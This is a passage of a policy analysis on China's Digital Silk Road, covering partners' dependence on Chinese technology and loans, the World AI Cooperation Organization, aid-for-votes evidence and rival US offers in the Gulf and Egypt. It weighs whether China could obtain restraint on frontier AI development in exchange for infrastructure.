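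Even so, nobody has publicly shown that Huawei built a backdoor into the equipment. New America points out that Chinese intelligence could have broken in without the company's knowledge, perhaps through ordinary security flaws, which British inspectors have found in large numbers in Huawei's code. In a second case, which came to light in January 2020, suspected China-based hackers took footage from the headquarters' security cameras. The NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE says in *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* that it is unclear whether the two cases are linked.

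The data was probably stolen, since the two newspapers reported the theft separately and the AU decided to replace its servers, but Huawei's involvement remains unproven. The AU replaced the servers within about a year. Switching suppliers is fairly easy for one building but would have been harder for a national network.

### Owing money and needing the technology

A government can depend on Chinese technology without owing China money, as Saudi Arabia does when it uses Chinese clouds, or owe money for technology it hardly uses. Foster and colleagues report that in 2022 Kenya's Auditor General found faulty, idle or unpowered equipment from a Chinese-financed digital project. Kenya could have thrown that equipment away without harming any public service, but would still have had to repay the loan.

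Digital loans are a small part of what African governments have borrowed from China. Foster and colleagues put them at nearly $14 billion of the $183 billion borrowed between 2000 and 2023, or less than 8 per cent. Zambia's external debt was $16.7 billion in 2021, and it owed about 30 per cent of that to Chinese lenders. Its largest planned digital loan, the $333 million deal for digital government that later fell through, would have made up only 2 per cent of its external debt.

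Ethiopia is the main exception. It took about a fifth of all Chinese digital loans to Africa over the same period, and for a time it depended on China in both ways. In 2006 ZTE agreed to lend most of the money for a $1.9 billion expansion of the telephone network. In return, ZTE got the exclusive right to supply and install telecommunications equipment in the country for three years.

Sri Lanka built the port of Hambantota with Chinese loans and in 2017 leased it to a Chinese state company for 99 years. The lease brought in about $1.1 billion in cash and did not cancel the loans, and Sri Lanka owed more to bondholders than to China. The port is nevertheless the standard example for critics of Chinese lending, who often describe it as a "debt trap" in which China deliberately lends more than a country can repay and then takes assets or political concessions.

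The escrow accounts that secure many Chinese loans are better evidence for the critics. Thibaut cites AidData's finding that in low-income, commodity-exporting countries, the cash in these accounts averages more than 20 per cent of a year's public debt payments to all foreign creditors. A lender holding that much of a government's money has a strong position in any dispute.

The evidence against a deliberate trap is stronger. Foster and colleagues attribute Zambia's debts to many Chinese banks and contractors lending separately, while state companies borrowed with little oversight from the government. Nobody on either side kept track of the total. The pandemic and higher global interest rates then turned existing problems into a wider crisis. When Ethiopia struggled to pay for its railway, China Exim Bank agreed in 2019 to extend the loan from 20 to 30 years. China also took part in the G20's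 debt restructurings for African countries, and its new lending fell as borrowers' problems grew.

Debt can still give China influence that it never planned to have. But to use debt to back a demand about AI, China would have to rely on its much larger loans for railways, dams and power lines, because most countries' digital loans are too small to matter.

### Where lock-in weakens

Using several suppliers is the simplest protection. If our imaginary government had put half its applications on an American cloud from the start, its engineers would already know both systems, and a dispute with the Chinese supplier would threaten only the other half. Running both costs more, and the government may lose a bulk discount.

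Data-localisation laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country, have a more mixed effect. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both have such laws for personal data. Foreign cloud companies have to build there and obey local rules to serve these markets. El Kadi finds that both Chinese and American firms adapt to what Gulf governments want, including requests for access to users' data. The Saudi state-linked operator STC owns 55 per cent of Alibaba's local cloud venture and runs it, while Alibaba licenses the core technology to it. Beijing could press Alibaba to withdraw the licence, but a Saudi company would still have the buildings and the customers.

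In a small country with no American cloud region, a law that bars ministries from storing records abroad could strengthen lock-in to Chinese suppliers, because a Chinese-built data centre may be the only legal place to keep those records.

Saudi Arabia has gone furthest in playing China and the United States off against each other. It signed a memorandum with Huawei on cloud computing and AI during Xi Jinping's visit in December 2022, and it has also sought advanced American AI chips. CNAS's *How the U.S. Can Counter China's Digital Silk Road in Saudi Arabia* (2025) concludes that Riyadh will resist full alignment with American technology. China would also have to be careful about threatening Saudi Arabia, because it needs Saudi oil. El Kadi puts China's purchases of Saudi crude in 2023 at $53.8 billion, 17 per cent of its crude imports. Very few DSR partners have comparable leverage over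 China.

Indonesia hedges from a weaker position. Its officials have preferred China as a partner for investment and infrastructure and the United States as a partner for security. Huawei supplied much of the hardware in the country's networks, but American firms lead in cloud services and frontier AI. Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that this balance may soon become untenable because digital infrastructure increasingly counts as a security matter. They recommend ways for Washington to win the contest, so they may be too quick to assume that Indonesia, which has so far bought from both countries, will have to choose between them.

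American dominance of the cloud market also limits dependence on Chinese suppliers, although sources differ on its extent. Thibaut says American companies own about 70 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure and Chinese companies nearly all the rest. Thibaut also puts the Chinese share of cloud clusters in Indonesia at 57 per cent, although more American than Chinese companies have cloud regions there. Thibaut gives China the entire Malaysian market, but Amazon has had a cloud region there since August 2024. Whatever the exact shares, most of the larger DSR markets have an American alternative.

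Open-weight models create the least dependence of any layer because they also run on other companies' chips. A ministry that moved Alibaba's Qwen from Huawei to Nvidia hardware could keep its changes to the model and would mainly have to adjust and test the software around it. Qwen3 reportedly supports 119 languages and dialects, including Burmese and Urdu, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4. A government may prefer Qwen3 for that reason, but choosing it would not tie the government to Chinese hardware. The exception is a managed service such as Alibaba's Bailian, where customers adapt and run models on Alibaba's platform. A customer that builds applications around that platform would have to rebuild part of them to move elsewhere.

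### Less dependence on the United States

Many partner governments see the DSR as a way to become less dependent. Bagwandeen writes that African countries are building local data centres to rely less on foreign states, notably the United States and European countries, and that Huawei's representatives publicly offer to help them achieve "data sovereignty". Thibaut writes that Chinese diplomats also present AI as a matter of development and national sovereignty.

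A government that can buy only from American companies is exposed to decisions in Washington. Farrell and Newman's main examples of network power are American, and the United States has threatened to stop its companies from using a cable with a Chinese builder. A government that adds a Chinese supplier has an alternative when either side makes a demand, and can get better prices from both.

The benefit disappears if a government replaces the American system with the Chinese one instead of using both. A government that moves all its records from an American cloud to a Huawei-built data centre gains custody of them but still relies on a foreign company for parts and expertise. Bagwandeen calls absolute data sovereignty a "pipe dream" for most African countries until they have the skills, regulations and money to develop their own technology.

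### What dependence gives China

Dependence on Chinese suppliers gives China a stronger position in later negotiations. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage". China can gain this advantage without any prior agreement, and may never use it.

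The switching-cost rule puts a rough limit on how much China could demand. Suppose China threatened to shut off the national cloud in the example unless the government turned away frontier AI projects. The government would be better off giving in only if obeying cost less than leaving. With all five layers, leaving costs $60 million but the cheaper rival saves $32 million, for a net cost of $28 million, so the government would refuse any demand that cost it more than that.

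Low Chinese prices raise that limit. If the Chinese cloud were 20 per cent cheaper than its rival, the rival would charge $25 million a year. Leaving would then cost $40 million over eight years on top of the $60 million, so China could demand something worth up to $100 million. This assumes the government has time to move. A sudden shutdown would do more damage, so China could demand more by threatening one.

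A large frontier project could be worth more than that to its host. A 500-megawatt data-centre park running constantly for eight years would use about 35 billion kilowatt-hours, and selling it that electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would bring in $1.75 billion. A country like Laos could sell much of that power to someone else, so it would lose only the difference in revenue if it refused the park. If the park paid 10 per cent more than the next-best buyer, that difference would be about $160 million, before counting taxes or jobs. China could make a much bigger demand of a country that depended on it for a national mobile network, which might cost $1 billion to replace.

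China would also weaken its leverage by using it. Farrell and Newman recount that Britain dominated the world's undersea cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. Similarly, if China cut off one customer's cloud services, others would look for a second supplier, and Alibaba and Huawei would lose sales.

Restraint that China obtained by threat would be fragile. A government that gives up frontier projects under threat has a strong reason to reduce its dependence, and it can do so most cheaply when its equipment next needs replacing. After that, China would have no leverage, and the government would have no reason to keep any promise it had made. If the government had instead agreed to restraint in exchange for a benefit, it would have a reason to keep its word for as long as China kept providing that benefit.

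## What China asks of its partners and what it has received

Chinese leaders have said for decades that their aid carries no political conditions. Premier Zhou Enlai made this one of his eight principles of foreign aid in 1964, and Xi Jinping repeated it at a summit with African leaders in Beijing in 2018. Taken literally, the principle would rule out offering a data centre in exchange for AI restraint. In practice China makes exceptions, the largest of which concerns Taiwan.

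### Paying for recognition

Beijing refuses diplomatic relations with any government that recognises Taipei, which can also expect little or no Chinese state finance. China has also paid governments to switch. Costa Rica moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in June 2007, and a court later made its government publish the terms. *Cash Helped China Win Costa Rica's Recognition*, a 2008 article in The New York Times, reported that China had agreed to buy $300 million of Costa Rican bonds and give $130 million in aid. This was an inducement in the strict sense, because Costa Rica knew the condition before it got the money.

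Recognising Beijing rather than Taipei also seems to be a condition of digital loans. Tugendhat and Voo chart the African countries that borrowed from China for technology projects, and they show 26 borrowers from 2000 to 2014. Four African states recognised Taipei for all or nearly all of that period: Burkina Faso, Eswatini, The Gambia, and São Tomé and Príncipe. None of them is among the 26. The Gambia resumed relations with Beijing in 2016 and appears in the chart for 2015 to 2018. This evidence is only suggestive, because more than half of Africa's 54 countries did not borrow in the first period, and four countries picked at random would all be non-borrowers about one time in fifteen.

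China has treated Taiwan as a vital interest since 1949, and it has never shown comparable concern about where other countries train AI models. But the Costa Rican deal shows that Beijing will pay another government to change its policy when it cares enough about the result. Recognition also suits such deals because anyone can see whether an embassy has opened or closed. Governments can still switch back, as Nauru did when it recognized Beijing in 2002, returned to Taipei in 2005 and recognized Beijing again in 2024.

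### Loan contracts and joint declarations

Chinese lenders write some political conditions into loan contracts. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021), the study of 100 contracts that Devex described, found that the China Development Bank treats a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default and can then demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. About nine in ten of the contracts also let the lender cancel the loan and demand repayment if the borrower's laws or policies change significantly.

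Commercial lenders use policy-change clauses too, mainly to protect themselves against new taxes or expropriation. A state bank could invoke such a clause more freely. If a government that owed money on a Chinese data centre passed a law to attract frontier AI projects, the bank might call that a significant change of policy. The bank's case would be weak unless the law threatened repayment, but a government short of cash might not want to contest it.

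The rule that borrowers must buy Chinese goods is a condition too, but a commercial one.

Agreements between governments are much looser than loan contracts. Tugendhat and Voo cite research by Taylor Fravel and colleagues, who collected BRI memoranda and found that all were non-binding and that they typically lasted five years. The only two they obtained from Africa, signed by Algeria and Sudan, did not mention the DSR. A memorandum with the Australian state of Victoria mentioned it only at the end of a list of things the two sides would promote, as "Digital Silkroad Cooperation, etc."

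China also expects diplomatic support, though it usually describes this as mutual. In a 2015 declaration, China and its African partners promised to strengthen coordination in the United Nations and other international bodies on issues of common interest. The promise includes no penalty and doesn't specify particular votes, so a government that sides with China on most questions but against it on one has not clearly broken it.

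A limit on frontier AI would be a new kind of demand. The Beijing Initiative of 2023 contains no such limit, and neither does a statement on AI by the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc in which China is a leading member. In the passage quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the leaders promise to support members' AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis" and to respect national sovereignty. However, both texts are public, so demanding terms would be unlikely to appear in them.

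### A new organisation in Shanghai

The newest evidence of what China wants from its partners is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 along with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026). The plan calls AI "an international public good", in the translation of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

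Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more countries signing on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

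Many governments have stayed out so far. The conference that opened the day after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

The agreement gives WAICO a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, says that any state may join and that the Council can admit observers and set up working groups. It lists three priorities:

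- to build members' AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development;
- to support the United Nations in governing AI.

SESEC's account mentions no duty to limit the development or hosting of powerful models. It says WAICO aims to reduce risks and promote safe and trustworthy AI, and a working group could in theory draft limits to serve those aims. But the agreement also commits the organisation to respect national sovereignty, which a member could cite against any limit it disliked.

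For now, WAICO can ask very little of anyone. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) cites a Tsinghua University study which found that WAICO's budget, operating mechanisms and membership structure were still unsettled. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. The other members had therefore signed but not ratified the agreement by then, and a state is not normally bound by a treaty of this kind until it ratifies.

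### What Xi offered

Xi announced three offers at the conference on 17 July (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. China will also set up centres for AI applications with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

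The training offer comes to 1,000 places a year, which is few for each country. If they all went to the 36 countries that had joined China in WAICO by the end of July, each would get about 28. But Xi offered them to developing countries in general. If the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, shared them equally, each would get seven or eight. Tugendhat and Voo record that in 2019 Xi offered BRI countries 5,000 opportunities for exchanges, training and joint research over five years, which also averages 1,000 a year.

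A seminar place can still help a ministry with few AI specialists, and a better storm warning can save lives, but neither gives a country the chips or electricity to train a frontier model. The application centres might include some computing, but Xi did not specify a budget or capacity for them.

Xi did not make any of the three offers conditional on joining WAICO, let alone on staying out of frontier AI. Only 30 countries will get MAZU, and Chinese officials will presumably choose them, so they could favour governments that had turned away frontier projects. But a government considering a data-centre park worth hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to give it up for weather software.

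China's offers and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are both meant to spread the use of AI, an effort that has barely begun, and neither limits AI development. Veronika Blablová, one of three analysts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), says WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries.

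Some members want more AI capability. According to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global, Cambodia's prime minister called for developing countries to get broader access to advanced models and computing power. A Chinese request for restraint would disappoint a government that had joined to get that access.

### Human control without a limit

In his speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

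This is the closest the speech comes to a motive for restraint, because a government that feared losing control of advanced AI would have a reason to reward others for not building it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) goes further and says China's vision resists AI models that train themselves and escape human control. But Xi did not say how large a training run would be too dangerous or which types of system countries should refuse to host. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. She notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

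In the same passage Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which commentators read as criticism of American export controls. It would be awkward for China to object when Washington restricts other countries' access to AI hardware and then ask those countries to limit their own work on frontier AI.

China may soon restrict foreign access to its AI models. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November suggests that no general ban was in force by then. If China began to license downloads, it could reserve the best models for governments that accepted its terms, which it cannot do while anyone can download them. But licensing would also damage the appeal of Chinese models, which rests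 partly on users not needing permission.

### The Chinese account and its critics

Chinese officials present WAICO as meeting a demand from countries that the AI boom has left behind. Xi called it a response to "the call of the Global South" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The foreign ministry's spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, emphasises that WAICO gives developing countries more of a voice in AI governance.

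There is demand for China's help with capacity building. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia this way, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Ethiopia's technology ministry described membership in the organization (WAICO) as a sign of its commitment to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

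Some critics see WAICO as a sales channel for Chinese technology. Vaknin, writing for an Israeli security institute, calls it "a mechanism designed to expand the adoption of Chinese technology" and expects users who build on Chinese models to find switching harder over time. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, similarly calls WAICO a pathway for moving developing countries onto China's AI stack. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 is more concerned about norms. He argues in the CEIAS collection that training officials and setting standards gradually shape what governments regard as normal, and that China would use WAICO to promote state control of information.

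Both sides expect WAICO to spread Chinese AI, but they disagree about whether the recipients will be better off. The critics have little evidence so far because the organisation has hardly started work, and Vaknin concedes that open weights can reduce dependence on a supplier. But WAICO's role is to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and with its headquarters in Shanghai, it will probably find many of those suppliers in China.

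If the critics are right, China has even less reason to ask for restraint, at least until a partner's AI ambitions benefit an American rival.

### Ten African governments and a new internet protocol

China might still have asked for restraint privately, or might do so later. In either case, it matters whether its money has changed what partners do. Tugendhat and Voo tested this using a dispute at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

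Between September 2019 and May 2020, Huawei, Chinese state carriers, two universities and the industry ministry proposed that the ITU start work on "New IP", a new set of rules for moving data across the internet. They argued that the existing rules, TCP/IP, would be too slow for uses such as remote surgery. Critics replied that New IP would give governments more central control over the internet. The United States, Britain and other Western European countries opposed the work.

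In July 2020 ten African countries submitted a joint statement supporting a Chinese proposal to the ITU's study group on future networks. It was the only time in the eleven years Tugendhat and Voo examined that a group of African countries had done so there. Burundi joined the ten in a parallel statement to another study group.

For the lending data, they started with 142 Chinese technology loans to Africa and kept the 90 whose projects were complete or under way. The loans came to a little over $10 billion between 2000 and 2018. They then compared the borrowers with the supporters and found "very little connection". Eight of the ten supporters had borrowed, but most borrowers said nothing, including Ethiopia, which had taken about a third of the money.

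Their charts and text also allow a rough count of both groups, and their borrowers can be compared with SESEC's list of WAICO members.

| African countries | Backed New IP in July 2020 | Signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 that borrowed for technology, 2000–2018 | 8 (25 per cent) | 10 (31 per cent) |
| 22 that did not | 2 (9 per cent) | 3 (14 per cent) |

On each occasion, borrowers were more than twice as likely as non-borrowers to back China, but with so few countries, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The New IP result also depends on whether Côte d'Ivoire had borrowed. Tugendhat and Voo write that it had not, but their charts show that it had. If the charts are right, nine of 33 borrowers and one of 21 non-borrowers backed New IP, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

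A narrower comparison favours their conclusion. Only 18 African countries submitted anything to the study group in those eleven years, so most of the countries that did not sign had made no submissions on any subject. Among the 18, eight of the ten that signed had borrowed, as had six of the eight that did not, which is nearly the same proportion. This comparison is also flawed, because Tanzania and South Sudan are among the 18 only because they signed.

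Tugendhat and Voo go too far when they write of "ruling out loans as an explanation". Fifty-four countries and one statement cannot rule out a modest effect. They also counted only loans, and they note that Huawei sells most of its equipment without any. But a strong effect should have shown up, and Ethiopia's silence is hard to explain if China was asking its biggest customers to return favours.

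China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance offers two other explanations: China persuaded these governments by ordinary diplomacy, or the governments liked the idea anyway. It considers the second more likely. The policy brief of the same name explains that Western technology companies dominate the body that maintains TCP/IP, whereas every country has one vote at the ITU. Nigeria, one of the ten, banned Twitter a year later, and a government willing to do that would have found more national control attractive even without a loan.

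A country that could profit from hosting frontier AI projects has no such reason to favor restraint, so China would have to persuade governments rather than find ones that already agree.

Countries that supported China on one issue have not reliably supported it on the next. Of the ten countries that backed New IP, only Senegal, Tanzania and Zambia had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026. Ethiopia, which was silent on New IP in 2020, was a founding member of WAICO.

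### Aid and votes at the United Nations

UN General Assembly votes provide far more data than a single statement. Countries that receive more Chinese aid tend to vote with China more often, but a simple comparison cannot show whether the aid or the votes came first.

Suppose ten governments vote with China 90 per cent of the time because they share its views on sovereignty, and ten others do so 70 per cent of the time. If China lends $100 million to each of the first ten and nothing to the others, a researcher would find that borrowers vote with China 20 percentage points more often, even though the loans changed no votes.

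*Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) found that Chinese aid favours friendly countries. It used data on Chinese state finance to Africa from 2000 to 2013 to estimate how the amount a country received varied with its politics, its needs and its economic ties to China. Foreign policy best explained who got aid in the strict sense, meaning grants and very cheap loans, while economic interests better explained who got loans on more commercial terms. The Economist, citing an earlier version of the research in 2016, reported that African countries that voted with China an extra 10 per cent of the time would get 86 per cent more aid on average.

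That figure describes how China's aid responds to votes, so it does not show that aid changes them. It could still reflect a kind of inducement, because some governments may vote with China if they know it rewards support. But China would also be giving the same money to governments that would have voted with it anyway.

*The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2013) examined China's trade with African and Latin American countries between 1992 and 2006. It tried to separate cause from effect with a statistical model that allowed for the possibility that countries already friendly with China trade more with it. It found that the more a country traded with China, the more its foreign policy converged with China's. However, trade depends on thousands of private buyers and sellers, so a government can't offer it as a reward as easily as it can offer a loan.

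A cleaner test needs something that changes the value of a country's vote without changing its opinions. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used temporary membership of the UN Security Council to test American aid this way in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* Ten of the council's fifteen seats go to temporary members for two years at a time, often by regional rotation. A country's vote becomes much more valuable when it takes a seat, whatever it thinks of the United States. They found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it was on the council and fell back soon afterwards.

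This is good evidence that a great power pays for votes when they matter, but it comes from the United States and measures what the donor paid, not how many votes changed. China may well do the same, but its lending is harder to study this way because so much of it is secret and goes to multi-year construction projects, which are hard to time to a two-year term.

Some of China's diplomatic successes don't show whether Chinese money influenced anyone. For example, Xi's speech cites a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which China promoted and members adopted by consensus, so no country had to choose a side.

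### Why a vote is a poor test of a costly promise

Even firm proof that China could buy votes would not show that it could buy restraint on frontier AI. Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can get credit in Beijing for its vote without having to change anything at home. New IP would have required even less. If the ITU had adopted the proposal, its members would only have agreed to study a new protocol, and companies could still have ignored it.

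Turning away a frontier AI project could cost a government a lot. In the earlier example of a 500-megawatt data-centre park, the electricity premium was worth about $160 million over eight years, not counting taxes or jobs. A government that would vote with China in return for a training programme might still refuse to give up that much.

A vote also takes only a minute, and China can check the record the same day. Restraint would have to last for years, and the reward for breaking it would grow because each new developer looking for land and power could make a better offer. The cabinet that signed the pledge might lose office, and its successor would have to keep turning down those offers without having received any credit for the pledge.

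Studies of aid and voting also use the wrong sample for this question, because they cover every country with a seat, and most of those countries could not host a frontier AI project. Senegal's support for New IP is weak evidence of what Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would accept.

Costa Rica's 2007 switch of diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing is a better precedent because Costa Rica gave up the generous aid that Taipei provided to its Central American allies. China put up $430 million for this single decision by a small country, about $300 million of it in bonds that Costa Rica would repay. China could see immediately that Costa Rica had kept its side of the bargain.

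## How American and other offers change a partner's choices

Costa Rica gave up aid from Taipei when it switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 2007, so China's $430 million had to beat what Taipei was already paying. A government that wants a data centre is in a similar position if an American company also offers to build one. The better its outside option, meaning the best deal it could get without China, the less China can ask in return for a data centre.

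The earlier example of a $200 million Chinese loan at 2 per cent is worth $107 million to a government that would have to pay 9 per cent elsewhere. That government would come out ahead if the promise it made in return cost less than $107 million. If an American lender offered the same sum over the same 20 years at 5 per cent, the American loan would be worth $61 million by the same formula. The government would then accept a Chinese condition only if the promise cost less than the difference, $46 million.

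Sometimes the rival offer is a large AI cluster, which a promise of restraint would rule out. China would then have to compensate the partner for losing the whole project. But the main weakness of American offers in Africa is that the projects may never be built, which makes the offers worth much less than their headline figures.

### What Washington has to offer

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the programme, American companies can form consortia to sell chips, data centres, models and applications as one package, and the government promises help with licences, diplomacy and finance for the packages it chooses. *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, an article from theCUBE Research, reports that the programme had not produced any deals by early September 2026. A consultant who sells advice on such purchases wrote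 the article, so his judgements need some caution.

The Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to, insures and buys shares in private projects in developing countries. In December 2025 Congress raised the limit on its total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. The limit covers every sector, and the DFC may never reach it. Schutters (2026) reported in *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town* that the DFC announced a large investment in Africa's digital infrastructure in November 2026.

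The US Export-Import Bank helps foreign customers buy American goods, much as China Exim Bank does for Chinese goods. The US bank can have up to $135 billion in financing outstanding. In 2025 it approved $66 million for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, the first data centre it had backed in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Africa Briefing. This amount is slightly less than the cost of Senegal's Diamniadio centre and a third of what Kenya borrowed from China Exim Bank.

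American export credit usually costs more than the cheapest Chinese loans. The United States follows an agreement among rich exporting countries that sets a minimum interest rate, based on government bond yields, and requires buyers to pay at least 15 per cent up front. China has not joined the agreement. Its ordinary export credits also cover at most 85 per cent of the cost, but its concessional loans, at 2 or 3 per cent, are well below the minimum rate.

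The State Department says it has helped close 37 commercial deals in Africa, worth $25.67 billion, since Trump returned to office (Fox News, *US beats China on Africa data centers and AI infrastructure deals*, 2026). The figure is the value of private contracts in all sectors, so it gives little indication of how much Washington lends and is not comparable with the $2.1 billion that Chinese lenders promised Africa in 2024.

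Neither the United States nor China reliably delivers quickly. Gulf states have needed American licences for AI chips since 2023. Trump announced large chip deals on a visit there in May 2025, but the approvals were still pending some time later, according to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*. The two wealthy buyers received them in November, six months after the announcement. On the Chinese side, Benin waited five years between signing its airport contract and signing the loan.

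### The American condition: remove Huawei

Washington also attaches conditions to digital infrastructure, the best known of which concerns Chinese equipment. G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to divest from Huawei so that a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft could go ahead, according to Fortune (2025). theCUBE Research adds that G42 removed its Huawei hardware and accepted conditions on personnel.

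The United Arab Emirates (UAE) benefited from this. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 and to HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 the department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category for close American allies, so Emirati companies no longer need a licence for each purchase of advanced chips.

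G42's case is the closest real precedent for trading infrastructure for restraint. The United States offered G42 AI technology on condition that it give something up, and G42 agreed. But G42 gave up a supplier, not its AI ambitions, which then grew. The bargain also worked because G42 could not buy anything as good as Nvidia's chips elsewhere, and Huawei has no chip that would give China the same leverage over a customer. Even so, some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate from China entirely, which suggests that such promises are hard to verify from outside.

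The United States has also used a threat. In May 2025 it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking American export rules, though it later softened the wording (Fortune, 2025). Such a threat lowers the value of China's offer without improving America's. A government that fears penalties will want a bigger discount before it buys Ascend chips, which leaves China less room to ask for a promise of restraint as well.

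### Egypt: a small Huawei bid and a large private project

The Egyptian government put AI data centres out to tender, and Huawei's bid became public in August 2026. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei would supply 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud that trains AI models. It would supply another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, for two smaller clusters that run trained models. Huawei would build everything in 12 months. According to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026), the system would serve the military, surveillance and public services, including a national population database.

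All 2,008 chips would cost about $40 million at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. Their combined peak speed is roughly that of 300 Nvidia B300s. If the training cloud ran for 90 days under the assumptions used earlier for a thousand chips, it would perform about 1/115 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

China could therefore have asked Egypt to stay out of frontier AI without making Huawei's product less useful, but apparently nobody asked. theCUBE Research finds that neither side's offer restricts how Egypt may use the technology. Stan points out that Huawei has been trying for more than a year to complete a first confirmed export of Ascend chips. An extra demand would have made that sale harder.

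The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi arrived in Cairo on 1 September. When Stan wrote in late August, no federal money for it had been confirmed. theCUBE Research expected finance to decide the outcome. Egypt owes foreign creditors more than $165 billion and is short of dollars, and it had doubled a currency swap line with China that gives Egypt's central bank access to renminbi. In its view, a bid priced in dollars and without cheap credit could not compete.

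Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but signed no concrete AI agreements, according to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula. The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met a "US consortium of data centre developers". On 8 September, Vodafone Business, Cassava and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric signed agreements for a data centre with Nvidia technology (Williams (2026), *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). Later that month, Egypt was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead (2026), *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

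Lee overstates the September deal in presenting it as a win for Washington. Vodafone is British, Cassava is African and Elsewedy is Egyptian, so the main American contribution is the chips. The project is also commercial, and no public information connects it to the government tender. Egypt does not appear to have named a winner for that tender, so Huawei may still get the contract.

Lee puts the private project at 200 megawatts and $1 billion, but Williams reports an initial capacity of only 20 megawatts. If a B300 uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts would power 100,000 of them. At Epoch's price of $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $4 billion. So $1 billion can't pay for a 200-megawatt centre full of Nvidia's best chips, though it could pay for the first 20 megawatts.

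A full 200 megawatts would be enough to match Grok 4's training run, while 20 would fall well short. Egypt has therefore signed up for a site that might one day host frontier work. Promising not to host such work would now require Egypt to give something up, whereas a year earlier it would have given up almost nothing.

### Kenya: a billion dollars that never arrived

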